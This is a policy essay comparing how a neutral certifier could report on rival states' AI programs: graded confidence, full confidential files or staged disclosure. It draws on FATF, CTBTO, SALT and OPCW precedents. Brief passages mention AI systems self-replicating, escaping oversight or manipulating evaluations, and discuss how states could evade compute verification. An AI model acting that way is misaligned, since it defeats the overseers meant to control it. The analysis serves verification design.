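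Even FATF's black list has gradations. In October 2026, FATF continued to call for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for extra checks on dealings with Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF also took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that it also warned Vietnam about slow reform.

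Grey-listing is expensive for a country even though it restricts no transactions. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that it cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Foreign banks see the country as a riskier customer and do less business with it. Countries recover only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, probably because rebuilding banking relationships takes longer than ending them.

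Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a much larger average fall of 7.6 percent of GDP, using data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Several older studies found little or no effect. The newer estimate is narrower because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done in anticipation. The exact cost is therefore uncertain, but a middle grade can clearly do harm that the graders never ordered, which might include an attack when the countries involved are nuclear-armed rivals.

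### A pact that does not depend on trust

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's Risk Group, wants to apply some of these methods to AI. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, such as AI systems that copy themselves or escape oversight. They would choose early warning signs in advance, such as rapid growth in AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations and unusual increases in computing power. If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that compliance is the rational choice.

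An earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026), shows most clearly what the proposal takes from finance. The model combines shared norms, criteria based on real-world outcomes, independent expert panels and escalating consequences for non-compliance. States and companies that comply would gain trust and market access. Wagman prefers this model to nuclear arms control because private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure around the world, whereas nuclear programs belonged to states and had identifiable facilities.

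The proposal fits well with graded reports. Most of the warning signs are quantities that rise gradually, and brakes that come on before a catastrophe need a measure of how close it is. The two states could still set a yes-or-no test for each sign, but the tests would not show that a number was approaching the limit.

The losses that follow a bad FATF grade would be harder to reproduce in AI certification. FATF's grades do damage because countries depend on foreign banks, and Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in those more open to trade and capital. The United States and China can absorb much more pressure. Wagman accepts that an understanding between the two would not be enough and calls for a broader coalition, such as the G20. A coalition could make a bad grade more damaging, but it would also bring in more governments with views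 on what the grade should be.

### Do readers understand probability words?

A grade is useful only if State B understands what the certifier meant. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described this problem in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. An American estimate in 1951 had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

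A more reassuring CIA survey from the same period asked intelligence analysts and policy officials to put odds on common expressions. For "probably", the most frequent answers were 75 percent among analysts and 70 percent among officials, and about nine in ten people in each group answered close to their group's figure. The groups differed more on "highly likely", which most often meant 90 percent to analysts and 80 percent to officials, so an official would have seen twice the risk of the event not happening. Respondents agreed less on expressions of time, splitting among two to three, two to four and two to five years for "next few years".

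These people worked in one government and in the same language. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from the reports of the UN's climate panel, which uses terms such as "very likely" with defined meanings. They took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. A certifier that wrote "very likely" would therefore reassure State B less than it meant to. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

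*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an earlier experiment in which people's interpretations of the panel's statements of uncertainty also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. This is worrying for rival states, because hawks and doves in State B might each read a graded statement as confirming what they already believed.

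Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test of the ICD 203 terms in *Verbal probabilities*, with 924 people online. When participants had no guidance, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time on average. When the range appeared in brackets after each term, the figure rose to 66 percent. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not help much. The certifier should therefore put the number in the sentence every time, not in an annex.

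Printing numbers helps, but a third of the interpretations were still wrong in the best condition, and none of these experiments involved leaders deciding whether to attack. A plain figure such as "90 percent" would leave less to interpret than a word with a range, but many analysts dislike giving one. Dhami (2018) notes that intelligence reports typically use words, which people generally prefer when expressing their own uncertainty. It also warns that errors compound when one report builds on another. A certifier's statement would normally be exposed to this problem, since State B's intelligence service would probably summarize it before any leader saw it.

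### Would graders retreat to the middle?

A certifier that reports 99 percent confidence and is wrong will look incompetent, but no single outcome can prove a report of 70 percent wrong. A cautious grade is therefore safer for the certifier, and NIU saw an apparent default to "moderate" confidence in most American intelligence products. A certifier that called every claim "likely" would be less useful than one that gave a plain pass or fail.

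However, the drift may be milder when analysts have to state probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts against what later happened. The analysts were very good at separating events that occurred from those that did not, and they made few forecasts between 40 and 60 percent. They were too cautious, though, especially on questions that mattered more to policymakers, and almost all of the questions a certifier of AI programs would work on are of that kind.

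ODNI instructs analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, but this instruction changes little unless their judgments can be checked. Forecasts of public events can be scored once the date has passed, but a secret training run might never be discovered, and a certifier that reported twice a year would need 50 years to issue 100 statements. The two states could instead hold trial inspections at a test site, where a separate team hides violations in some of the trials. If the certifier said it was 95 percent confident that there was no violation in each of 100 trials, about five should contain one. If none did, the certifier was too cautious. Such trials would not capture the pressure of a real crisis, but they would give the certifier a track record and a reason to use the whole scale.

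### Would states bargain over their grades?

A state has an interest in persuading the certifier to raise its grade, and a scale with many levels leaves room for many small concessions. Raising stated confidence from 85 to 90 percent looks harmless, whereas changing a fail to a pass is plainly a reversal. But a small concession also misleads State B less about the program. With pass/fail verdicts, all the pressure falls on cases near the threshold, where a concession changes the whole verdict.

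FATF's procedures show how to limit the bargaining. As FATF describes them, the country under review has to prove that it complies, and it has no say in who the assessors are. It can comment on the draft and meet the assessors, but they alone decide what text and ratings to propose. FATF's members can overrule a rating only by consensus, and the country under review has no vote.

Politics again influences the process when countries are listed. Kida and Paetzold describe grey-listing as the result of a case-by-case process "subject to debate and repeated extensions". Weaker countries may also fare worse for reasons unrelated to bad faith. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, points out that countries with less administrative capacity make up a disproportionate share of the grey list, and that the staff who must report on reforms are often the same people who should be carrying them out.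 For AI, a separate grade for evidence would reduce this unfairness by letting the certifier distinguish poor records from signs of a hidden program.

The larger difficulty is that a certifier serving two rivals would lose its whole purpose if either walked out, whereas FATF has dozens of members and can risk offending one. State A could therefore threaten to leave over a low grade. State B might push for a lower one, since that would strengthen its demands for access or its excuse for sabotage. As with a pass/fail verdict, the best protection would be a rule agreed before the inspection. The rule could not anticipate every finding, but the certifier would have to explain in writing any grade that departed from it.

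## The case for detailed confidential reports to selected states

The main argument for giving State B a detailed report is that a great power will not stake its survival on another body's summary. If the certifier is wrong about State A's program, State B suffers the consequences, so it will want to see the evidence and judge for itself.

### What the evidence adds to a verdict

Even a small doubt about the certifier limits how much a verdict can reassure other states. Suppose State B thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a violation and a 10 percent chance that State A has bribed the certifier, which would then pass State A whatever it found. Even if an honest certifier never made a mistake, a pass could lower State B's estimate of a violation only to about 4 percent. Better inspections would not lower it further, because State B's remaining doubt is about whether the certifier was bribed.

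Evidence also lets State B test the inspectors. State B may already know from spying how many chips some of State A's halls contain. If the report matches those figures, State B has a reason to believe the rest of it.

State B may also know things that the certifier does not. In the earlier example, the monitors at one of State A's halls stopped reporting for 14 days. Suppose State B's satellites photographed that hall in infrared every day. A "Pass" or "90 percent" alone would give State B no reason to look at those pictures. A detailed report would name the hall and the dates, and State B could then check the pictures to see whether the chips were giving off heat. If the hall was cold on even three of the 14 days, the chips did not have time to complete a forbidden run.

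*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares several rules for what may leave a secure AI data center. Under one of the strictest, auditors stay inside with the researchers and cannot send anything out. The plan acknowledges that this means "handing off trust" to the auditors, because nobody outside would know enough to oversee them. A government that fears for its survival is unlikely to trust auditors that much without detailed reports.

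### A draft agreement that forbids filtering

Scher and colleagues take the argument furthest. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks, under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The technical body would have to give those two countries "all information it receives or generates", without filtering or withholding any of it.

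Scher and colleagues believe both countries will insist on verification based on their own analysis. Each country would therefore run its own verification effort, drawing on its intelligence agencies, and the technical body would supply both efforts. One country might then catch something the other missed.

The file would include a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, giving the location, number and type of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days. The file would also contain monitoring data, inspection results and advance reports of training runs. Washington and Beijing would not have to rely on the file alone, because a run in the monitored range could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing.

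The no-filter rule, read literally, conflicts with other parts of the draft. The technical body may ask for copies of a model during training, but a country may access a model it did not train only if the owner agrees. Inspectors at a suspected site must pass on only information relevant to the agreement. The technical body must also conceal whistleblowers' identities unless disclosure is strictly necessary.

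The conflict over whistleblowers is the most serious, because the United States and China would be inspected states as well as recipients. If a Chinese engineer told the technical body about a secret training run, Beijing would receive that report in its unfiltered file. An American engineer would have the same problem with Washington. The rule against filtering therefore needs at least one exception, and applying it would require someone to filter the files.

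Other members would receive much less. The council could invite selected countries to its discussions and give them sensitive information for that purpose. A country that suspected another could demand an explanation within five days. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the country could take it to the council, which would provide "appropriate information". The technical body could circulate summaries of its tests on new models, and its director-general could release details to all members or the public if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

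Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for such a small council. The United States and China lead in AI, no agreement would work without both, and two countries can change the rules faster than 20. These are good reasons for letting the two make decisions, but they do not show that other countries need less evidence.

### Inspectors from both countries inside the labs

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would remove the intermediary. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter labs and data centers, question employees, and read but not change the companies' code, work logs, internal messages and records of chip use.

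Choussat and Khoja, both at the Center for AI Safety, argue that this requires no new technology. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so a company could give inspectors permission to read them. Inspectors could have AI agents search the records for possible violations. To look for hidden projects, the inspectors would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips each country had declared, then check satellite images and electricity use. Choussat and Khoja think rivals can steal most of the companies' secrets anyway.

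The proposal would help most with the hardest claim to certify, that a state does no automated AI research beyond an agreed level. An inspector could find the jobs that used the most computing power, ask the researchers what those jobs were for, and check how long AI agents had worked without supervision. Two governments could still disagree about the level, but they would be using the same records.

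Inspections are weaker when some sites are closed to inspectors. One reader of the LessWrong version of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that classified projects would stay closed and that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. The reply was that large numbers of chips are hard to hide, and that refusing to reveal their use would itself justify sabotage. That threat might persuade some governments to admit inspectors. But a state can have innocent reasons for closing a military data center, and Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. Treating every refusal as grounds for sabotage could lead to the needless attack that inspections are supposed to prevent.

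Choussat and Khoja's plan has no neutral certifier, and they think it would work without trust. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any such system can work without trust. That paper criticizes a different plan, for "trustless" verification between the United States and China, but the objection applies here too. The rivals would still have to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes, and each would have to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy.

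A neutral certifier could reduce several of these problems. Under whole-lab inspection, State B's own officers would read all of a company's messages. A certifier's staff could read them instead and pass on only those that bear on the claim. The certifier could also keep a sealed copy of the logs. If American inspectors reported a violation and China accused them of forging the evidence, the certifier could compare the disputed records with its copy, even if it offered no opinion on what they meant. Without that copy, other countries would have to decide which interested party to believe. Under this arrangement, the certifier would mainly collect and authenticate evidence, and the two governments would judge it.

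### Treaties that sent the data to the parties

Nuclear arms control offers precedents both with and without an intermediary. As Scher and colleagues point out, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START treaties, including New START, left verification to the parties themselves. Under START I, Washington and Moscow exchanged almost all the telemetry (the data a missile's sensors transmit in flight) from their missile tests. Each side also had to provide any playback equipment and formatting information the other needed to interpret the data. An AI treaty would need a similar provision, because a log full of a company's private abbreviations would be of little use to a foreign analyst.

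The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is closer to a neutral certifier. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is running. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, more than 300 facilities monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. The center in Vienna sends members the raw data and its analysis. It issues automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after an event, and an expert-reviewed bulletin within two days. CTBTO leaves "the final judgement" on a suspicious event to each member.

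Countries with equal access to data are not equally able to use it. Some members lack the staff or equipment to analyze what they receive, so CTBTO provides software and training. Its National Data Centres for All program is intended to enable each of the 187 signatories to do its own analysis (CTBTO 2026). An AI file would probably be harder to read than a seismic record, and fewer countries have people who could recognize a disguised training run. Without similar help, many recipients would rely on a summary from the certifier or an ally.

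The test-ban treaty also requires each member to protect information it receives in confidence and to use it only in connection with the treaty, according to the text reproduced by Nuke Watch. A certifier of AI programs could copy this rule, but enforcing it would be difficult. If State B learned from a report which cooling system to attack, State A might never be able to prove that the report was the source.

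The CTBTO can share its data so widely partly because tremors and traces of gas reveal little about how to build a bomb. A file on an AI program would describe its inner workings, as telemetry describes a missile's performance, and under START I the parties gave their telemetry only to each other. These precedents support giving sensitive data to a rival and less sensitive data to everyone, but they offer much less support for giving sensitive data to a long list of countries.

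### Who should get the file?

Scher and colleagues start with two recipients and leave later places on the council to negotiation, which would favor stronger countries. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends publishing nearly all AI research, with exceptions such as model weights and some training data. One of its arguments is that a cheater could more easily outwit a few overstretched government auditors than the whole public.

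A rule that better fits the certifier's purpose would send the file to any state that might otherwise attack, provided that state accepted the same inspections. But this would give states a reason to threaten sabotage, since a credible threat could get them the file. The inspection requirement would not discourage a country with a small AI program, which would have little to reveal.

However the recipients are chosen, the argument for detailed reports also applies to the states left out. If a great power will not rely on someone else's summary, Russia has no reason to rely on one that the United States and China have approved. The certifier could add Russia to the list, and then perhaps India, Britain and France, but each addition would give another government access to the secrets.

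Excluded states could still learn something from the recipients' behavior. The United States and China would each have much to gain from exposing the other's cheating, so if neither accused the other, both would probably be complying. This reasoning fails if the two have agreed to overlook each other's violations. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* raises the possibility that the two governments could collude to keep secrets from the world, and excluded states might be unable to tell such collusion from compliance.

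The draft agreement makes this gap in knowledge more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would allow any member, not just the two on the council, to take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes, if it had credible evidence of a forbidden attempt to build superintelligence. A country could therefore have the right to attack without having seen the file that would show the attack was unnecessary. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for disputes in the hope that countries would wait for a ruling, but an excluded country would still have to rely on someone else's judgment.

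A partial solution would be for the certifier to give the main rivals the file and everyone else its verdict on the same evidence. If State B read the file and publicly agreed with the verdict, other countries would have more reason to believe it, because State B would be the most eager to find fault.

### Checking the report against secret intelligence

State B can privately compare a detailed report with its own intelligence. In the case of the silent monitors, if its infrared pictures show a cold hall, State B can drop the matter without revealing that the pictures exist or what its satellites can see. A match between the report and the pictures is weaker evidence if State A could have staged it, for instance by writing the repair log to fit what it expected the satellites to record.

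If the pictures show a hot hall, State B needs an explanation from State A, but a pointed question about heat on certain days would reveal what the satellites can detect. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection of a suspected site requires credible information and the consent of every council member. If States A and B were the only members, State A could veto an inspection of itself, and State B might expose a source without getting an inspection.

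A neutral certifier could help by accepting tips in confidence. The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear programs, has used satellite images and documents from member states in its work on Iran. It also demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. An AI certifier could hide a visit prompted by a tip among its routine ones. If it inspected ten halls a month, nine at random and one because of State B's pictures, State A would not know which visit the tip had prompted.

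The no-filter rule would defeat this arrangement, because the technical body would have to pass State B's tip to State A. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to feel safe sharing information with the technical body. They suggest borrowing from a common practice among intelligence partners, under which the recipient of a secret needs the supplying agency's permission to pass it on. The body cannot follow both rules. It could instead send each state all the evidence from inspections of the other, but withhold the tips that prompted those inspections.

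### Would rival analysts agree?

A dispute over two tremors in western China gives some idea of what happens when rivals interpret ambiguous data. CTBTO (2026) said in a February 17 statement that its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, on June 22, 2020. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that. CTBTO therefore concluded that it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

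The United States was much more certain. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, described a Chinese nuclear test of magnitude 2.75 at the same time on the same day. According to Samaa TV's *US reveals evidence of 2020 Chinese nuclear blast*, Yeaw saw very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion and suggested that China might have muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber. China called the accusation a groundless pretext for new American tests.

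Outside experts did not settle the question. One of them, Dando, told NPR that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a nuclear test (Connecticut Public, 2026). CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that a search of several geological databases found no seismic event at the test site that day. The nearest candidate, a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometers away, was unlikely to be related.

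This was an imperfect test of whether analysts agree when they read the same file. Yeaw had looked at "additional data", so the American file may have been fuller than CTBTO's. Both governments also had political reasons for their conclusions, and the tremors were too small for the network to identify reliably, which left more room for argument. But recipients of an AI report would face similar conditions, since each would add its own intelligence to the shared file and interpret the result in light of its own interests.

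The shared data did narrow the dispute. The CTBTO and the American government agreed on when the ground shook, and the argument was about what caused it. A detailed AI report might do the same. States A and B could both accept the certifier's account of the gap in monitoring and disagree only about whether the chips were idle.

The CTBTO's statement also gave other countries a neutral assessment to compare with the American accusation and the Chinese denial. An AI certifier could do the same by attaching its own assessment to the file, even if the recipients insisted on making the final judgment.

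The rivals could also agree in advance on what further evidence would settle a doubtful case. In the test-ban system, radioactive particles or gas can show that an explosion was nuclear when seismic data cannot. For a hall whose monitors have stopped reporting, the equivalent might be a second power meter, owned by the certifier and on a separate circuit.

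## The case for disclosing more only when a problem appears

Most inspections would presumably leave little to dispute, and detailed reports on those would reveal secrets without resolving any doubt. Staged disclosure avoids this because the certifier reports only "Pass" unless it cannot honestly do so. If it inspected 31 sites twice a year and 5 percent of the results were unclear, it would have to release detailed findings for about three inspections a year instead of all 62.

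An innocent state can also resolve a false alarm. If a meter breaks, State A can show the certifier the repair bill and clear its name while revealing only a few secrets.

### Five steps from a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues list five responses to an ambiguous finding, in order of increasing severity. They set no deadlines and do not say who decides when to move to the next response. They also assume a single "verifier", which could be the rival itself. If a neutral certifier stands between the two states, State B need not learn everything the certifier learns.

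In a request for clarification, the certifier asks State A to explain the anomaly. State B learns at most that the certifier has a question. State A loses some staff time and any sensitive information its answer reveals. The US-China incident channel could carry such questions, though nobody has designed it for inspections.

In a **focused investigation**, the certifier applies its usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site, people or activity. It might take more random samples, interview more staff or run new tests. Similarly, the IAEA can respond to an unclear finding by recounting a plant's nuclear material, which is slow and expensive. State B may learn which site is in doubt. State A loses money and working time, but Baker and colleagues see this as an advantage because the expense gives states a reason to keep their records in order.

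In more intrusive verification, the sealed tests report more than yes or no, and more people look at the evidence. A yes/no answer is one bit, while the weights of a large model or a full set of training data may fill terabytes, so the certifier can ask for much more detail before a whole model could leak. However, Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or some of the data. The human checks would start with State A's own employees, who may already know the material, and could end with foreign inspectors reading State A's code. State B might then learn how State A builds its models, and State A could not undo that disclosure.

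**Precautionary pause.** State A turns off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation and loses the use of those chips. State B learns that no violation is continuing on the declared machines, but learns nothing about hidden machines or what happened before the pause.

Under a partial penalty, the enforcing states impose part of the penalty that a proven violation would bring, or impose the whole penalty with some probability. This is meant to deter a state from building up a large violation out of many small, deniable ones. If the full penalty were a six-month ban on large training runs, a case that remained doubtful might bring a two-month ban. State B learns little more about the program, and State A may be punished for something it did not do.

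### The commission that met in private

In December 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission, for the clarification step. It met in Geneva at least twice a year to discuss compliance and, in the words of its charter, "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". It had no neutral member. Each government relied on its own intelligence, and the proceedings were private.

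The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of the disputes. In 1973, the United States found that the Soviets were building silos of a new design. If the silos were meant to hold missiles, they would have violated a 1972 agreement that banned new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviets replied that they were hardened launch-control posts. Talks continued through 1976 while American intelligence collected more evidence, and in early 1977 the United States concluded that the explanation was true and closed the case.

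Other disputes ended without agreement on what had happened. American analysts suspected that the Soviets had used an air-defense radar to track ballistic missiles, a possible first step toward a forbidden missile defense. The Soviets denied testing it for that purpose, but the activity soon stopped. The Soviets objected to the large shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction. Washington insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. Ending the suspicious activity is an easy solution that Baker and colleagues do not list.

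The commission failed to settle the most serious dispute, over a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, and this one did neither. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report, describes the first exchange in 1983. The American commissioner asked the Soviets to halt construction until the two sides resolved the matter. His Soviet counterpart refused and called the charge groundless.

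*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) recounts the rest of the dispute. The Soviets maintained that the radar tracked objects in space. Three members of Congress who were allowed to visit in 1987 doubted this, and Soviet officials later had to concede in the commission that the radar would be poorly suited to that task. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it in a September 1989 letter to President Bush, after American officials had reportedly warned that a new treaty on strategic weapons would be hard to conclude otherwise. Dismantling began only around May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

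Moscow's explanation of the silos was true, so more evidence could only help Moscow's case. More evidence about the radar, however, exposed the violation, and the commission could not compel anyone to provide it or to stop building. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that Richard Perle, an American assistant defense secretary, accepted that the commission could deal with ambiguities but complained that "the problem is violations". Podvig and Woolf are more generous and think the talks gave both sides a common understanding of the facts, which made it easier to settle the matter once Gorbachev wanted to.

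### An inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the deadlines and compulsory access that the US-Soviet commission lacked. Under Article IX, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation, and the other has ten days to reply. The doubting member can also go through the OPCW's Executive Council, which may seek further clarification or call in experts. It can also request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

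As of July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). When members worried about the use of chemical weapons in Syria, Ukraine and elsewhere, they asked for specially arranged missions instead.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure also failed to prevent airstrikes on Syria. A coalition led by the United States launched them on April 14, 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. The strikes show that a state may choose force even when it has the right to request an inspection, though they are not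 a close parallel to preventive action against an AI program because they responded to an attack that had already happened.

One likely reason for the reluctance is that a request amounts to a public accusation. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as its director-general reminded members in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025), so one government has to accuse another. A certifier of AI programs should therefore be allowed to start the early steps on its own evidence. State B would not have to accuse anyone, and State A could treat the first question as routine.

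A procedure that nobody uses may also be hard to start in an emergency. As of May 2025, 51 OPCW members had not said where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. Countries with rival AI programs could find such gaps by rehearsing the whole procedure once a year.

### Thirty days to explain 100 megawatts

Suppose that one of State A's halls contains 200,000 chips. The certifier's meter shows that the hall drew an average of 260 megawatts in September, but its records of computing jobs account for only 160. If a busy chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt more than an idle one, the other 100 megawatts could have kept 100,000 chips busy all month. At the chip speed assumed earlier, those chips could have done 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the 10²⁶ limit for undeclared runs. The two states have given the certifier 30 days to resolve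 such cases.

| Days | Step | What the certifier finds | What State B hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Clarification | New cooling pumps used 20 megawatts. The other 80 could still have powered a run of 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. | "No verdict yet on one site." |
| 6–14 | Focused investigation | A second meter agrees with the first. A larger sample of job records contains no errors. Engineers say they were stress-testing replacement chips, which the job records leave out. | "One site's power use does not match its records." |
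| 15–24 | More intrusive verification | A sealed computer reports how much data the unrecorded chips exchanged in each of the month's 720 hours. They exchanged almost none, whereas a large training run needs constant exchange. An inspector reads the testing program on site. | "We are running further tests." |
| 25–26 | Finding | Technical error | "Pass. State A did not log some hardware tests and will log them in future." |

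The network data settled the case. The larger sample of job records could not have, because it was drawn only from records that State A had handed over. State B never saw the network data, but it did learn that State A had been testing hardware on a large scale, which might suggest an upgrade or a batch of faulty chips.

If State A had refused the sealed test on day 15, the certifier could have ordered the hall shut down until day 30. This would have cost State A about $144 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The pause would have stopped a run in progress, but a run that finished in September would already have produced a model.

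Suppose instead that State A cooperated but the network data were missing, and on day 30 nobody could explain the 80 megawatts. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* holds that the procedure must end in a finding of either technical error or malice. The threat of detection deters much less if cheaters can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if every malfunction counts as cheating. The overview leaves open how to design the procedure and what to borrow from the verification of other dangerous weapons.

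The requirement is a sensible goal, but the evidence may still be missing at the deadline. A certifier that had to choose on day 30 would then be guessing, and a guess of "malice" could be disastrous. It would be better to allow a third result, "unexplained", with a partial penalty that the states had fixed in advance. The US-Soviet commission tolerated unexplained cases such as the air-defense radar, but most of the danger ended when those tests stopped, whereas a finished AI model remains useful after the chips stop running.

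Even problems found to be "errors" should raise suspicion if there are too many of them. The system overview calls for tests that reveal the usual false alarms and their causes, and the same tests could show how often false alarms normally occur. If a program of State A's size normally produced two such errors a year, nine or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 4,000. The certifier could then treat that many errors as suspicious even if it had accepted the explanation for each one.

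### How both states could misuse the steps

News of a request for clarification can alarm State B. Suppose State B thinks a violation is 30 percent likely, and the certifier asks for clarification in 90 percent of cases with a violation and 10 percent of cases without one. If State B hears of a request, it should raise its estimate to 79 percent before State A has replied. The certifier could make a request less informative by also asking for clarification after a random half of the inspections that raised no doubts. The estimate would then rise only to 43 percent, but an innocent state would face more than five times as many requests.

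Privacy would help too. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the Senate committee that closed meetings let the two sides clear up ambiguous situations before outsiders concluded there had been a violation. But the meetings were not always secret enough. Before a special session on compliance in early 1975, several American publications speculated about Soviet violations, and Moscow complained. State B's government would also know about a problem from the start, unless the certifier first raised it with State A alone. That would delay State B's alarm, but State B might lose faith in the certifier if it later found out.

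State B could also raise false doubts to extract secrets. In the 1970s, Graybeal similarly warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to find out what American intelligence knew. State B would gain little by inventing a suspicion if the certifier alone could approve each new step. But a state that can sabotage a data center may also be able to tamper with a power meter and create a real mismatch. The second meter in the example therefore protects State A as well as State B, provided that one attack cannot reach both meters.

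An accuser can also cause trouble by revealing too little. The United States raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013 but did not identify it until late 2017, according to Podvig and Woolf. It showed evidence to some allies but never released the proof that would have supported its case to Russia. Moscow denied the violation and said it lacked details, and the treaty ended in 2019. Podvig and Woolf also blame vague treaty language and a lack of political will, so openness might not have saved the treaty. Still, State A cannot explain an anomaly without knowing what it is, so the certifier should have to give it the site, the dates and the size of the mismatch before the clock starts.

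Stalling is the obvious tactic for a guilty State A. The Soviets held out over the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years and once proposed turning it into a space research center, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Fixed deadlines would make stalling harder if a late or useless answer led automatically to the next step. State A could still send the certifier masses of irrelevant files, so the certifier would need the right to decide whether a question had been answered.

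Thirty days may still be too long for AI. The Krasnoyarsk radar took years to build and would have contributed little to a national missile defense, so the long argument over it did limited military harm. But a hall with 200,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. State A could start a forbidden run when the certifier asked its first question and finish before the sealed tests began.

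If the excess power use is still going on, the pause should therefore come first. The Soviets refused to stop building in 1983, so the states would have to agree to the pause in advance. A full shutdown would be expensive for an innocent state, but the certifier could instead cap the hall's power at the level its records accounted for. In the example, State A would have had to postpone some hardware tests and get an exemption for its pumps. It could also promise not to use or copy any model trained in the hall until the case was closed, although that promise would be much harder to check.

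## How much each form reassures a fearful rival

A certifier's statement can prevent an attack only if it lowers State B's suspicion below the level at which State B would attack. That depends on what the statement contains and on how often State B thinks the certifier is wrong.

### What a pass should do to State B's belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Suppose State B thinks State A is 20 percent likely to be in violation. The certifier catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly fails 5 percent of complying states. Now imagine 1,000 states that look just as suspicious to State B as State A does:

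- 200 are in violation. The certifier fails 180 of them and passes 20.
- 800 are complying. The certifier passes 760 of them and wrongly fails 40.

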